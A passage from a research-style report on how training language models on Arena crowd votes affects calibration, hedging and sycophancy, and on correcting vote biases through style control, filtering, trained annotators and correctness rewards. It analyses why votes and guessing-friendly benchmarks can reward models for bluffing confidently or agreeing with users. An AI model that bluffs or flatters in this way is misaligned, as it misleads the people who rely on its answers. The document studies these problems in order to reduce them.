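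MASK's 1,000 questions would be enough to detect a difference of about 5 points in lying between two copies, and the 3,298 messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote would be enough to detect a difference of about 3 points in sycophancy. Each copy would again need several training runs. Arena's visitors should also compare the copies blind, to show how many points of Arena score a developer would lose by training on the experts' choices instead.

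## Do models shaped by votes become less calibrated?

A model can avoid lying and flattery and still mislead people by sounding more confident than it should. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together needs to know whether the model has good grounds for its answer or is guessing. Training on votes could make this harder to tell in two ways. Voters may dislike answers that express uncertainty, and the training itself may raise the model's confidence regardless of what voters like.

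### Measuring calibration

A calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this comparison for language models. To test a model, researchers ask it many questions, group its answers by confidence and compare the confidence in each group with the accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

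| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points.

This model got 71 of the 100 questions right. If it had claimed 71% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped users decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore often also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

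"Confidence" can refer to a model's internal probabilities or to its words. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability the model gives each letter. For open questions, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) asks the model the same thing 50 times and counts how often it gives its most common answer. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the model's confidence is 70%. Stated confidence is whatever the model writes, such as "I'm fairly sure" or "90% certain". A model can give two answers equal probability internally and still state one of them as fact. Arena's voters see only the words, so any effect of their votes on the internal probabilities is a side effect of training.

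### When bluffing pays

Suppose a model writes that it is 70% sure the capital of Australia is Canberra. A voter who knows the capital can tell that the answer is correct, but not whether 70% was the right level of confidence. That depends on how often the model is correct when it claims 70%, and the voter has seen only one case. Votes can still favour calibration on average if voters punish confident errors more than hedging.

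An illustration with invented numbers shows when they would. Let a confident tone gain a, compared with a hedged one, when the voter catches no error, and lose b when the voter catches one. Let p be the chance that the answer is right and v the chance that the voter checks it. The voter catches an error with probability v(1 − p), so the expected gain from sounding confident is

a · [1 − v(1 − p)] − b · v(1 − p)

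This is negative, and hedging pays, only if

v(1 − p) > a / (a + b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 1, the right-hand side is about 0.09. Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right. When 10% of voters check, the left-hand side is 0.04 and bluffing pays. When 30% check, it is 0.12 and hedging pays. Solving for p gives the level of confidence below which a model should hedge if it wants votes:

| Share of voters who check | Hedging pays when the chance of being right is below |
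| --- | --- |
| 5% | never |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 100% | 91% |

The checking rate matters a great deal, and it probably varies by subject, since few subjects are as easy to check as mathematics. In the mathematics battles that Jung and colleagues studied, voters chose the right answer over the wrong one 74% of the time. If voters who didn't spot the error guessed at random, about 48% must have spotted it. At that rate, hedging would be worthwhile on any answer with less than about an 81% chance of being right.

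The tone of an answer may also affect whether people check it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on nearly 90% of the confident openings and nearly 90% of the plain ones, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. A model that hedges is therefore more likely to be checked than one that bluffs. Arena's voters have one advantage over these participants because they see two answers. If the two contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, which gives voters a reason to check.

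### A small penalty for hedging

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* gives the best estimate of how hedging affects votes on Arena itself, holding judged accuracy, length and other style features constant. Tentative hedging lowers an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.10, which gives it a win rate of about 47.5% against an otherwise identical answer. Adding an emoji would make up the loss, and a drop in judged accuracy from 10 to 9 hurts slightly more than the hedging. "Assertive hedging", the paper's term for what is presumably wording that signals confidence, lowers the log-odds by 0.05, so voters on average seem to prefer a plain statement to either kind of hedging.

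Users differ widely. The standard deviation of the taste for tentative hedging is 0.30 logits, three times the size of the average penalty. If tastes follow a normal distribution, as the researchers assume, about 37% of users like hedged answers better. (The standard deviation is itself uncertain, with a standard error of 0.14.)

Training could turn this small penalty into a large change in behaviour, as it can with a small preference for agreement. By the same formula, training multiplies the odds that a model hedges by e^(−0.10/λ). About 18% of the answers in the data contain tentative hedging. From that rate, a λ of 0.1 would reduce hedging to 7.5% of answers, and a λ of 0.05 to 3%. This assumes that the reward model learns the average taste exactly, that training reaches the optimum and that nothing else in the reward favours hedging.

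A model that hedges on things it knows well is miscalibrated, so fewer hedges would not necessarily mean worse calibration. The effect depends on whether voters treat hedges on right and wrong answers differently, and the published estimate is a single average for both. About 69% of the answers have an accuracy score of 7 or more. If the effect of a hedge were −0.25 logits on those answers and +0.23 on the rest, the average would still be close to the published −0.10, but training on the votes would teach a model to hedge where it is more likely to be wrong. A uniform penalty of 0.10 would produce the same average and teach the model to stop hedging altogether.

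### Reward models and confident wording

A reward model can dislike hedging far more than people do. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, using answers that differed in how confident they sounded. Zhou and colleagues also examined four of the preference datasets behind it:

| Wording | Average reward | How people's choices compare with plain text |
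| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain statement | 4.03 | – |
| Confident | 0.82 | plain text chosen 9% more often |
| Hedged | −1.86 | hedged text chosen 9% less often |

If these rewards follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that people would choose the plain answer over the hedged one 99.7% of the time, but the people in the datasets only mildly preferred plain answers. The test used very short answers, which were probably unlike most of the reward model's training data, so much of the penalty for hedging may be an error of the kind Gao and colleagues studied in over-optimised models. None of the four datasets contains arena votes, but the people in them, like Arena's voters, disliked hedges without favouring displays of certainty.

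Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, adding a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, whether the answer was good or bad. One of them was a version of ArmoRM, which was also among the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues tested with crowd votes, without reporting calibration.

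People rarely ask a chatbot to end its answers with a confidence score out of ten, so a reward model learns little about such scores from ordinary preference data. It may associate high numbers with good answers. That could damage the calibration of a model that a developer trains to state its confidence, but it would be a flaw in the reward model, not evidence that voters like overconfidence.

### Before and after preference training

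OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the pre-trained model's internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's matched much less well. Post-training also made GPT-4 much better at rejecting common misconceptions, so a model can become more truthful and less calibrated at the same time. OpenAI used several kinds of feedback and did not separate their effects.

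Zhou and colleagues found a similar change in wording. The GPT-3 and Llama 2 base models used more hedges than confident phrases, and the versions trained on human feedback did the opposite. In a larger test of nine public models, answers with confident wording were wrong 47% of the time and hedged answers 68% of the time, so the wording still carried some information.

Leng and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning with ordinary reward models and recorded the models' stated confidence before and after. They report that training worsened calibration, but their results are less clear than that. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B, calibration error rose on five of six tests when the model answered without reasoning first, but never by more than 1.7 points.

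One result for Llama3-8B shows how calibration error can fall without the model's confidence becoming a better guide to which answers are right. On school mathematics problems that it worked through step by step, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and its calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points, but its AUC barely moved, from 0.51 to 0.52. A model that always gives 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its rate of wrong answers, which here would be 45.2 points before training and 26.1 after. The measured errors are close to these values because the model's confidence was near 100% both times, and they fell because it solved more problems correctly.

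Nakkiran and colleagues compare internal confidence more cleanly, using three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had direct preference optimisation was significantly miscalibrated. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), direct preference optimisation likewise had the worst calibration of the methods compared. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports a large calibration error, 25.2 points, on medical questions for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

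### Why any reward can raise confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training minimises. In pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, the penalty is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. If the model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it can reduce its average penalty by lowering its confidence to 60%. Training therefore tends to remove such gaps. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation have no such built-in correction.

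Even a reward based on perfect knowledge of the facts can make a model overconfident. Suppose that on a certain kind of question a model gives one answer with probability 70% and another with probability 30%, and each is right that often, so the model is calibrated. Training then rewards it with 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If the model can't tell the questions apart, the first answer earns 0.4 points more on average. With λ at 0.1, the odds of giving that answer rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and its probability climbs from 70% to 99%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

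Several experiments from 2026 also suggest that the training method can harm calibration, though none of them uses votes. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on a small Qwen model using identical data. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation made calibration worse. For direct preference optimisation, the researchers built the pairs themselves, preferring a correct label over either an incorrect label or an empty answer.

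*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses three small models to compare rewards that penalise misplaced confidence to different degrees. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the same overconfidence in a common method of training models on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

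A drop in internal calibration after training on votes would be weak evidence against the votes, because training on a perfect answer key could cause the same drop. The case against votes is stronger for how confidently a model words its answers, since voters penalise hedges directly, but the study that measured this penalty did not train a model on it.

### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, offer another explanation for overconfident answers that doesn't involve votes. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge to score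 answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts.

They propose telling the model the confidence it needs, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% sure.

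The bluffing condition also applies to these exams. An ordinary benchmark catches every error (v = 1) but deducts nothing for it (b = 0). The threshold a/(a + b) is then 1, and admitting doubt never scores higher than bluffing. Arena voters catch fewer errors but can punish the ones they catch by choosing the other answer. Votes could therefore encourage bluffing less than exams do, at least on questions that voters can check.

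A company that trains on votes will usually also want high benchmark scores, so the two explanations can both be true. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), an overview, argues that developers optimise what they measure and mostly don't measure calibration. It also gives causes that involve neither votes nor benchmarks. For example, instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

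### Arena rank and hallucination tests

If votes encouraged bluffing, models with high Arena scores might do worse on tests of invented or false claims. The AI-testing company Giskard has compared Arena scores with results on its own benchmark, Phare. Its *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* warned that the models ranked highest on LMArena were not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination. Its later *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) reported more mixed results. Arena scores correlated strongly with factual accuracy but hardly at all with willingness to challenge a false premise in a question, though the post doesn't give the figures. Giskard suggests that voters may prefer models that don't contradict them.

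Neither result shows what votes do to a model. More capable models know more facts and win more battles, so the link with factuality would appear even if training on votes made models somewhat less factual. The missing link with false premises is just as ambiguous. Let C be a model's capability and T the amount of tuning for voters' approval. Suppose that both raise its Arena score, A, but that tuning lowers its resistance to false premises, H, as much as capability raises it:

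A = C + T

H = C − T

If C and T are independent and have the same variance across models, the covariance of A and H is σC² − σT² = 0. The correlation would also be zero if neither capability nor tuning affected resistance.

Differences in capability confound comparisons of calibration in the same way. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on questions from American medical licensing exams. When GPT-4's internal confidence was about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar level. GPT-4 was both stronger and better calibrated, even though post-training had reduced its calibration. A before-and-after comparison within one company, like xAI's tests of lying and sycophancy in Grok 4.1, would remove only some of this confounding.

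*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) also measures something slightly different from calibration. Most of its hallucination tests check whether a model states or accepts something false, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. The closest to a calibration test is the debunking test, which a model passes by either rejecting a false claim or expressing uncertainty. Ten of the 17 models tested did significantly worse when the user sounded sure of the claim, with accuracy falling by up to 15%.

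In another Phare experiment, Le Jeune and colleagues told models to answer briefly, and the models' resistance to misinformation fell by up to 20%, perhaps because a model needs space to explain why a question rests on a mistake. Arena's voters like longer answers, and that preference could help a model correct false premises, even if the voters' dislike of hedging makes it sound too sure.

### Separating the votes from the method

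Researchers could test whether voters penalize hedging less when an answer is inaccurate, without training a model or collecting new votes. The data from Fradkin and colleagues already record which answers hedge and how accurate an AI judge, GLM 5.2, rated them, so researchers could estimate the hedging penalty separately for accurate and inaccurate answers. GLM 5.2's scores are least reliable in the middle of the scale, so the estimate should rely mainly on answers that are clearly right or clearly wrong.

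A controlled test would use questions with known answers and show visitors two versions of the same answer, one plain and one hedged. Half the answers would be right and half wrong. With 6,000 votes on each half, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points, small enough to detect a 2.5-point penalty for hedging. Some visitors should also see a link to the correct answer, which would show how votes change when checking is easy.

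The experiment that would test votes for sycophancy could also show whether the votes or the training method causes overconfidence. Researchers would use direct preference optimisation to train one copy of a model on voters' choices and another on experts' choices. They would add a third copy, trained by supervised fine-tuning on the winning answers. They would then measure each copy's internal calibration, its stated confidence and how often it hedges on right and wrong answers.

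If both preference-trained copies lost internal calibration and the third did not, preference training itself would be the cause, and better voters would not help. If only the copy trained on votes stopped hedging on its wrong answers, the votes would be the cause.

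## Can votes be corrected before they are used for training?

Developers can still train on biased votes after removing the biases they can identify. In terms of V = Q + S, the aim is to estimate the style appeal S, subtract it from the vote score V and train on what remains.

How well votes can be corrected depends on the bias. A preference for whichever answer is on the left is easy to remove, because position has no bearing on an answer's quality. A preference for longer answers is harder to correct, since the extra text may be padding or may be something the user needed.

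### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the best-known correction, which adds style to the Bradley–Terry model. For each battle, LMSYS counted the tokens, headers, lists and bold passages in both answers and calculated a relative difference for each feature:

d = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then standardised each difference to give z, and fitted

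P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

Here β is the logarithm of a model's strength, and each γ is the effect of one style feature. A logistic regression fits all the βs and γs together, using the values that make the recorded votes most probable. It can separate strength from length because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are longer than usual, the regression attributes those extra wins to length through its γ. The adjusted ranking uses only the βs.

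Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the other three features had coefficients of 0.031 or less. An answer one standard deviation longer than that of an equally strong opponent should therefore win about 56% of the time, an advantage worth 43 Arena points. Removing it changed several models' ranks:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
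| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and tone in April 2025. An AI model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But after the regression controlled for formatting and for which model wrote each answer, the largest coefficient for tone was −0.043, compared with 0.238 for length. LMArena had noticed that newer models were more expressive, so very positive answers probably won partly because better models wrote them. The adjustment lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7.

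One of LMArena's examples of a "very negative" answer is a reply to someone who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The reply correctly states that this never happened and calls the question nonsense, which the classifier counted as a bad tone. If voters mark down such answers, adjusting for tone may help models that contradict their users, and that is a better reason for the adjustment than disliking cheerful answers.

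LMArena said it would soon offer the sentiment adjustment in every category, but it has not corrected every leaderboard in the same way. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. Visitors in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival arena that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

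### When style is part of the answer

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis could not separate length from useful content. A step-by-step explanation, for example, makes an answer both longer and better. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent examined this problem in *What Wins a Vote?* (September 2026), using Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They analysed 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner, and measured only the text visible when each person voted.

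They estimated the effects of style twice. The first estimate ignored which model wrote each answer, so it mixed differences between models with differences among the same model's answers. The second included a separate strength for each model, as Arena does, which removes each model's usual style from the comparison. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference in style raised the odds of winning.

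| Feature | Ignoring the model | Allowing for the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Average sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +32.3% | +16.8% |

Much of the apparent effect of style therefore came from differences between models. Popular models tended to use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60, so simply comparing winning and losing answers would overestimate the effect of bold text. The second column is a better guide, but it still doesn't measure the effect of adding bold to an otherwise unchanged answer. A model may use more bold when it has more to say, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading the figures as causal.

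Adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten ranks. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which uses a simpler adjustment, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first and Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th. These moves are not independent evidence that the adjustment is correct, even if they match a reader's existing view that GPT-5.3 is the better model.

Comparing the adjusted rankings with tests that involve no voting is a better check. If style won votes without reflecting quality, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to other measures of quality. Among the 38 models that also had scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. Adjusting for formatting reduced it to 0.703, and the full adjustment reduced it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment also lowered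 the correlation on the six other benchmarks with enough matching models. All these changes could be due to chance, and GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were not among the 38. Still, because the formatting adjustment lowered all seven correlations, it is hard to argue that style control produces a more accurate ranking of capability.

The effect of style also depends on the request. Bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 64% on questions about politics and government but only 15% on education, and it may have lowered them on translations. A single style coefficient will therefore correct too much for some requests and too little for others. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and showing voters the same content in different formats to measure the effect directly. A developer who trains on the votes needs a single reward, so they have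 to decide how much of the style effect to remove.

### From a corrected ranking to a corrected reward

Style control changes models' scores, not the votes. If a voter chose a padded answer over a better one, the padded answer is still the winner in the data, and a reward model trained on the votes will learn from that result.

The obvious remedy is to add the same correction to the reward model's loss. Let s be a style measure, such as the logarithm of an answer's length. The developer would minimise

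loss = −log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) + γ · [ s(winner) − s(loser) ] )

and afterwards discard the γ term and use r as the reward. This doesn't work if the training also chooses γ. In Arena's ranking, each model has a single β, which can't vary with the length of one answer. A reward model reads the answer, so r can depend on length. If r rises by c · s for every answer and γ falls by c, the loss stays exactly the same. Nothing in the votes determines how much of the preference for length ends up in r.

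The developer therefore has to fix γ, the weight on length, before training, perhaps at a value estimated from a ranking. Training then fits the reward r to whatever the length term doesn't explain. But if half of the measured effect of length came from useful content, the corrected reward will penalise useful content. Position bias doesn't cause this problem, because the reward model's input doesn't include which side of the screen an answer was on, so a term for position can absorb the bias during training.

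LMSYS, LMArena, and Zilinskas and colleagues did not train models on adjusted votes. NVIDIA adjusted its rewards for length when it trained its Nemotron models, but published no comparison with an unadjusted version. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested a length correction in direct preference optimisation without using crowd votes, and found that it did not prevent over-optimisation. The claim that style control improves a model trained on arena votes is therefore untested.

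### Filtering prompts and voters

Arena already removes some votes before it calculates rankings. It caps the number of battles for each of the most common prompts, which discards about 10% of all votes. Another filter removes conversations in which someone tries to find out which model is answering (less than 4%). Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, because their votes appear to be arbitrary.

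These filters are more useful for a leaderboard than for a reward model. Arbitrary votes mostly cancel out in training, and the filters would not flag a voter who makes the same mistake as everyone else as anomalous. A filter that kept only the voters who usually agree with the majority could even strengthen a shared bias.

It would be more useful to find the voters who notice errors. Arena could occasionally show visitors a pair of answers in which one is known to be wrong. Suppose careful voters choose correctly 90% of the time and careless ones 50%. If Arena kept everyone who got at least eight out of ten such pairs right, it would keep 93% of the careful voters and 5% of the careless ones. But few people vote often enough to be tested this way. In Arena's first public release, only 115 of 13,383 users had voted at least 25 times, and the others averaged roughly two votes each.

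Arena can also filter votes by prompt. Its Expert category contains the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specific knowledge and the deepest reasoning, while the older Hard category contains about a third of prompts. But a person who asks a difficult question may not know which answer is right. The Expert filter would also leave a developer who has 100,000 votes with only 5,500.

Movva, Milli and colleagues relabelled harmful examples to address one known problem, and there is better evidence for this approach. But they tested only the reward model and did not use it to train a chatbot.

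### Reasons and trained annotators

Requiring voters to explain their choices might make them read more carefully. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Social Arena*, a study of how well models handle social situations, such as a tense reunion between two former coworkers. Annotators had to point to specific content in each answer and could not write only that one was "clearer" or "more thorough". At least three people judged each pair, and the researchers discarded any batch of an annotator's work in which fewer than 75% of the checked items passed review.

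On 152 pairs that experts had labelled, an ordinary annotator picked the experts' label from four options 84% of the time, compared with 45% for the best AI judge. This shows that the annotators were reliable at this task, but no group voted without giving reasons, so training, pay and quality checks could explain the result just as well as giving reasons could. People can also invent a respectable reason for a choice they made because of the layout. The researchers did not train a model on the judgments. Recruiting and training annotators for 17,676 votes cost $132,400, or about $7.50 a vote. At that price, 100,000 votes would cost about $750,000.

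One test with a finished model used judgments from trained annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected judgments from more than 6,400 people on 40,476 pairs of answers. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge answers to scientific questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. Three to five people judged each pair and wrote a short reason. They could search the web but not use AI tools. NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed most closely and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

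The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning with three different reward models. All three tests in the table use AI judges.

| Version | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Reward from the new English data | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Reward from the new multilingual data | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| NVIDIA's earlier reward model | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

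The English data produced a large gain, but the earlier reward model also produced most of the gain on Arena Hard. Careful annotation did not remove the preference for length. The English reward model chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, yet it produced the weakest chatbot of the three. AI judges may have rewarded the same long answers that the English reward model scored highly. The prompts also differed between the runs, so the comparison can't show whether this explains the result.

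Wang and colleagues showed that trained annotators' preferences make a usable training target. But they did not train a version on crowd votes about the same answers, or report tests of lying, sycophancy or calibration, so it is still unknown whether annotators' preferences make a better target than crowd votes.

### Separate rewards for correctness

Even expert preferences are a poor substitute for checking an answer, which a developer can do for code by running it. The HelpSteer3 reward model trained only on software engineers' judgments picked the correct program in 54.8% of coding pairs on one test, where guessing would give 50%. Judging from the scores, the test probably had only 42 such pairs. The engineers were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the test counted only correctness.

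One way to combine the two is to add a separate reward, g, for factual correctness to the reward r learned from votes:

R = r + w · g

The developer could set g to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for exams. Whether this penalty discourages guessing depends on the weight w. Suppose t is 0.75, so g is −3 for a wrong answer, and suppose r is one point lower for "I don't know" than for a confident guess. A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an average g of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6. The model then earns a higher total by saying "I don't know" only if w is above 1.67.

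The sycophancy of GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 suggests that balancing several rewards is difficult in practice too. Neither OpenAI nor xAI published results for a version trained with different reward weights, and there is no such comparison for arena votes either. A correctness reward also can't score a letter or advice that has no answer key.

### Limits on drift

Developers can also raise λ to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. They don't need to know which biases the votes contain, but a higher λ weakens the useful effects of training along with the harmful ones. For example, Fradkin and colleagues estimate that tentative hedging lowers an answer's score by 0.10 logits and a minor error lowers it by 0.29. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of dropping a hedge by 2.7 and the odds of avoiding the error by 18. With λ at 0.5, it multiplies them by only 1.2 and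 1.8.

Gao and colleagues trained models with this penalty, using a gold reward model in place of people, and found that it worked no better than stopping training early. The penalty is a sensible precaution against over-optimisation, but it does not correct a bias that voters really have.

### Individual tastes

Some disagreements between voters are not errors. If one person likes short answers and another likes long ones, a reward based on their average suits neither. A developer could give each user u a personal set of weights for style:

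r_u(x, y) = r(x, y) + θ_u · s(y)

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) argue in *Personalized Benchmarking* that such differences are large. They ranked models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes in Arena's first release, then compared each personal ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which update after each battle.

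The lower figure is weak evidence about taste. These users submitted 59 different prompts on average and there were 20 models, so each user judged a typical model in about six battles. By Singh and colleagues' formula, a score based on six battles has a standard error of about 142 points, so personal rankings would look very different from the overall one even if everyone had the same taste. The two methods also used the same votes, so the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 must come from the methods. Gârbacea and colleagues could measure how much disagreement chance produces by shuffling the votes between users and repeating the analysis.

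The shortage of votes per user would affect training too. If users' tastes for length have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, a user would need to cast about 44 votes in evenly matched battles before their own record should count as much as the average across users. A service with regular customers could collect that many, but an arena where most people vote twice could not.

Personal rewards also make sycophancy worse, because someone who likes to be agreed with would get a model that agrees with them. A developer can avoid part of this by personalising length and layout while keeping the same standard of accuracy for everyone. Neither Gârbacea and colleagues nor Fradkin and colleagues tuned a chatbot to individual tastes, so the benefit to users is still a guess.

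### A developer with 100,000 votes

A developer might have 100,000 raw arena votes and want a better general assistant. If the votes resemble Arena's 140K dataset, about 27,500 are ties or "both bad" votes. Filters like Arena's would remove about 14% of the rest.

| Group | Votes | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ties and "both bad" | 27,500 | Leave out of the reward model |
| Repeated prompts and attempts to identify a model | 10,150 | Discard |
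| Most recent remaining votes | 10,000 | Hold back |
| All others | 52,350 | Train the reward model |

The developer should hold back the most recent votes from training because people will use the finished model on later prompts. Votes on near-identical prompts should stay on the same side of the split, and so should all votes by the same person if the data link them. By the pattern that Aouad and colleagues found, holding back 10,000 votes reduces the best achievable gain by less than 1%.

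The developer can use the held-back votes to measure how often the reward model agrees with the voter, to within about one percentage point. But high agreement could just mean that the model has learned the voters' biases. So trained annotators should judge 2,000 of these battles again, with time to check the facts. At the *Social Arena* price, three judgments on each would cost about $45,000. If annotators and voters disagree on 30% of the battles, the developer can use those 600 to measure how often the reward model agrees with the annotators rather than the voters, to within 4 percentage points.

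The developer would train three copies of the starting model on the 52,350 training votes. Copy A would use the raw votes. Copy B would use the votes with harmful examples relabelled and a fixed correction for length. Copy C would be trained like copy B, with an added reward for correct answers to new questions that have answer keys. New questions are needed because the votes don't include enough suitable ones. At the rate Jung and colleagues found, 100,000 votes would include only about 360 mathematics battles with one right and one wrong answer.

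The old votes can't measure the copies either, because nobody has voted on their answers. The developer needs new blind comparisons, about 5,000 for each pair of copies, from arena visitors and from people recruited elsewhere. All three copies and the starting model should also take tests that involve no votes:

| Property | Test | Difference it could detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 2,000 new questions with answer keys | about 3 points |
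| Honesty | MASK's 1,000 questions | about 5 points |
| Sycophancy | Bhattacharjee and colleagues' 3,298 messages | about 3 points |
| Calibration | The accuracy questions, with internal and stated confidence and hedging recorded | depends on the measure |

The list should also include a safety test, given how far Tülu 2's safety score fell after training on arena votes. The developer should set the largest acceptable loss on each test before seeing any results, and keep a second set of questions unused until choosing a final candidate. Picking the best of ten versions on a 1,000-question test would inflate the chosen version's score by about 2.4 points through luck alone.

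Suppose copy C then loses to copy A by 15 Arena points but makes fewer factual errors and gives in to users less often. C would win about 48 of 100 battles against A, instead of the 50 expected in an even contest. For an assistant that answers medical or legal questions, C's advantages would outweigh that small loss. For an app that only writes bedtime stories, the developer could reasonably release A if it passed the safety test.
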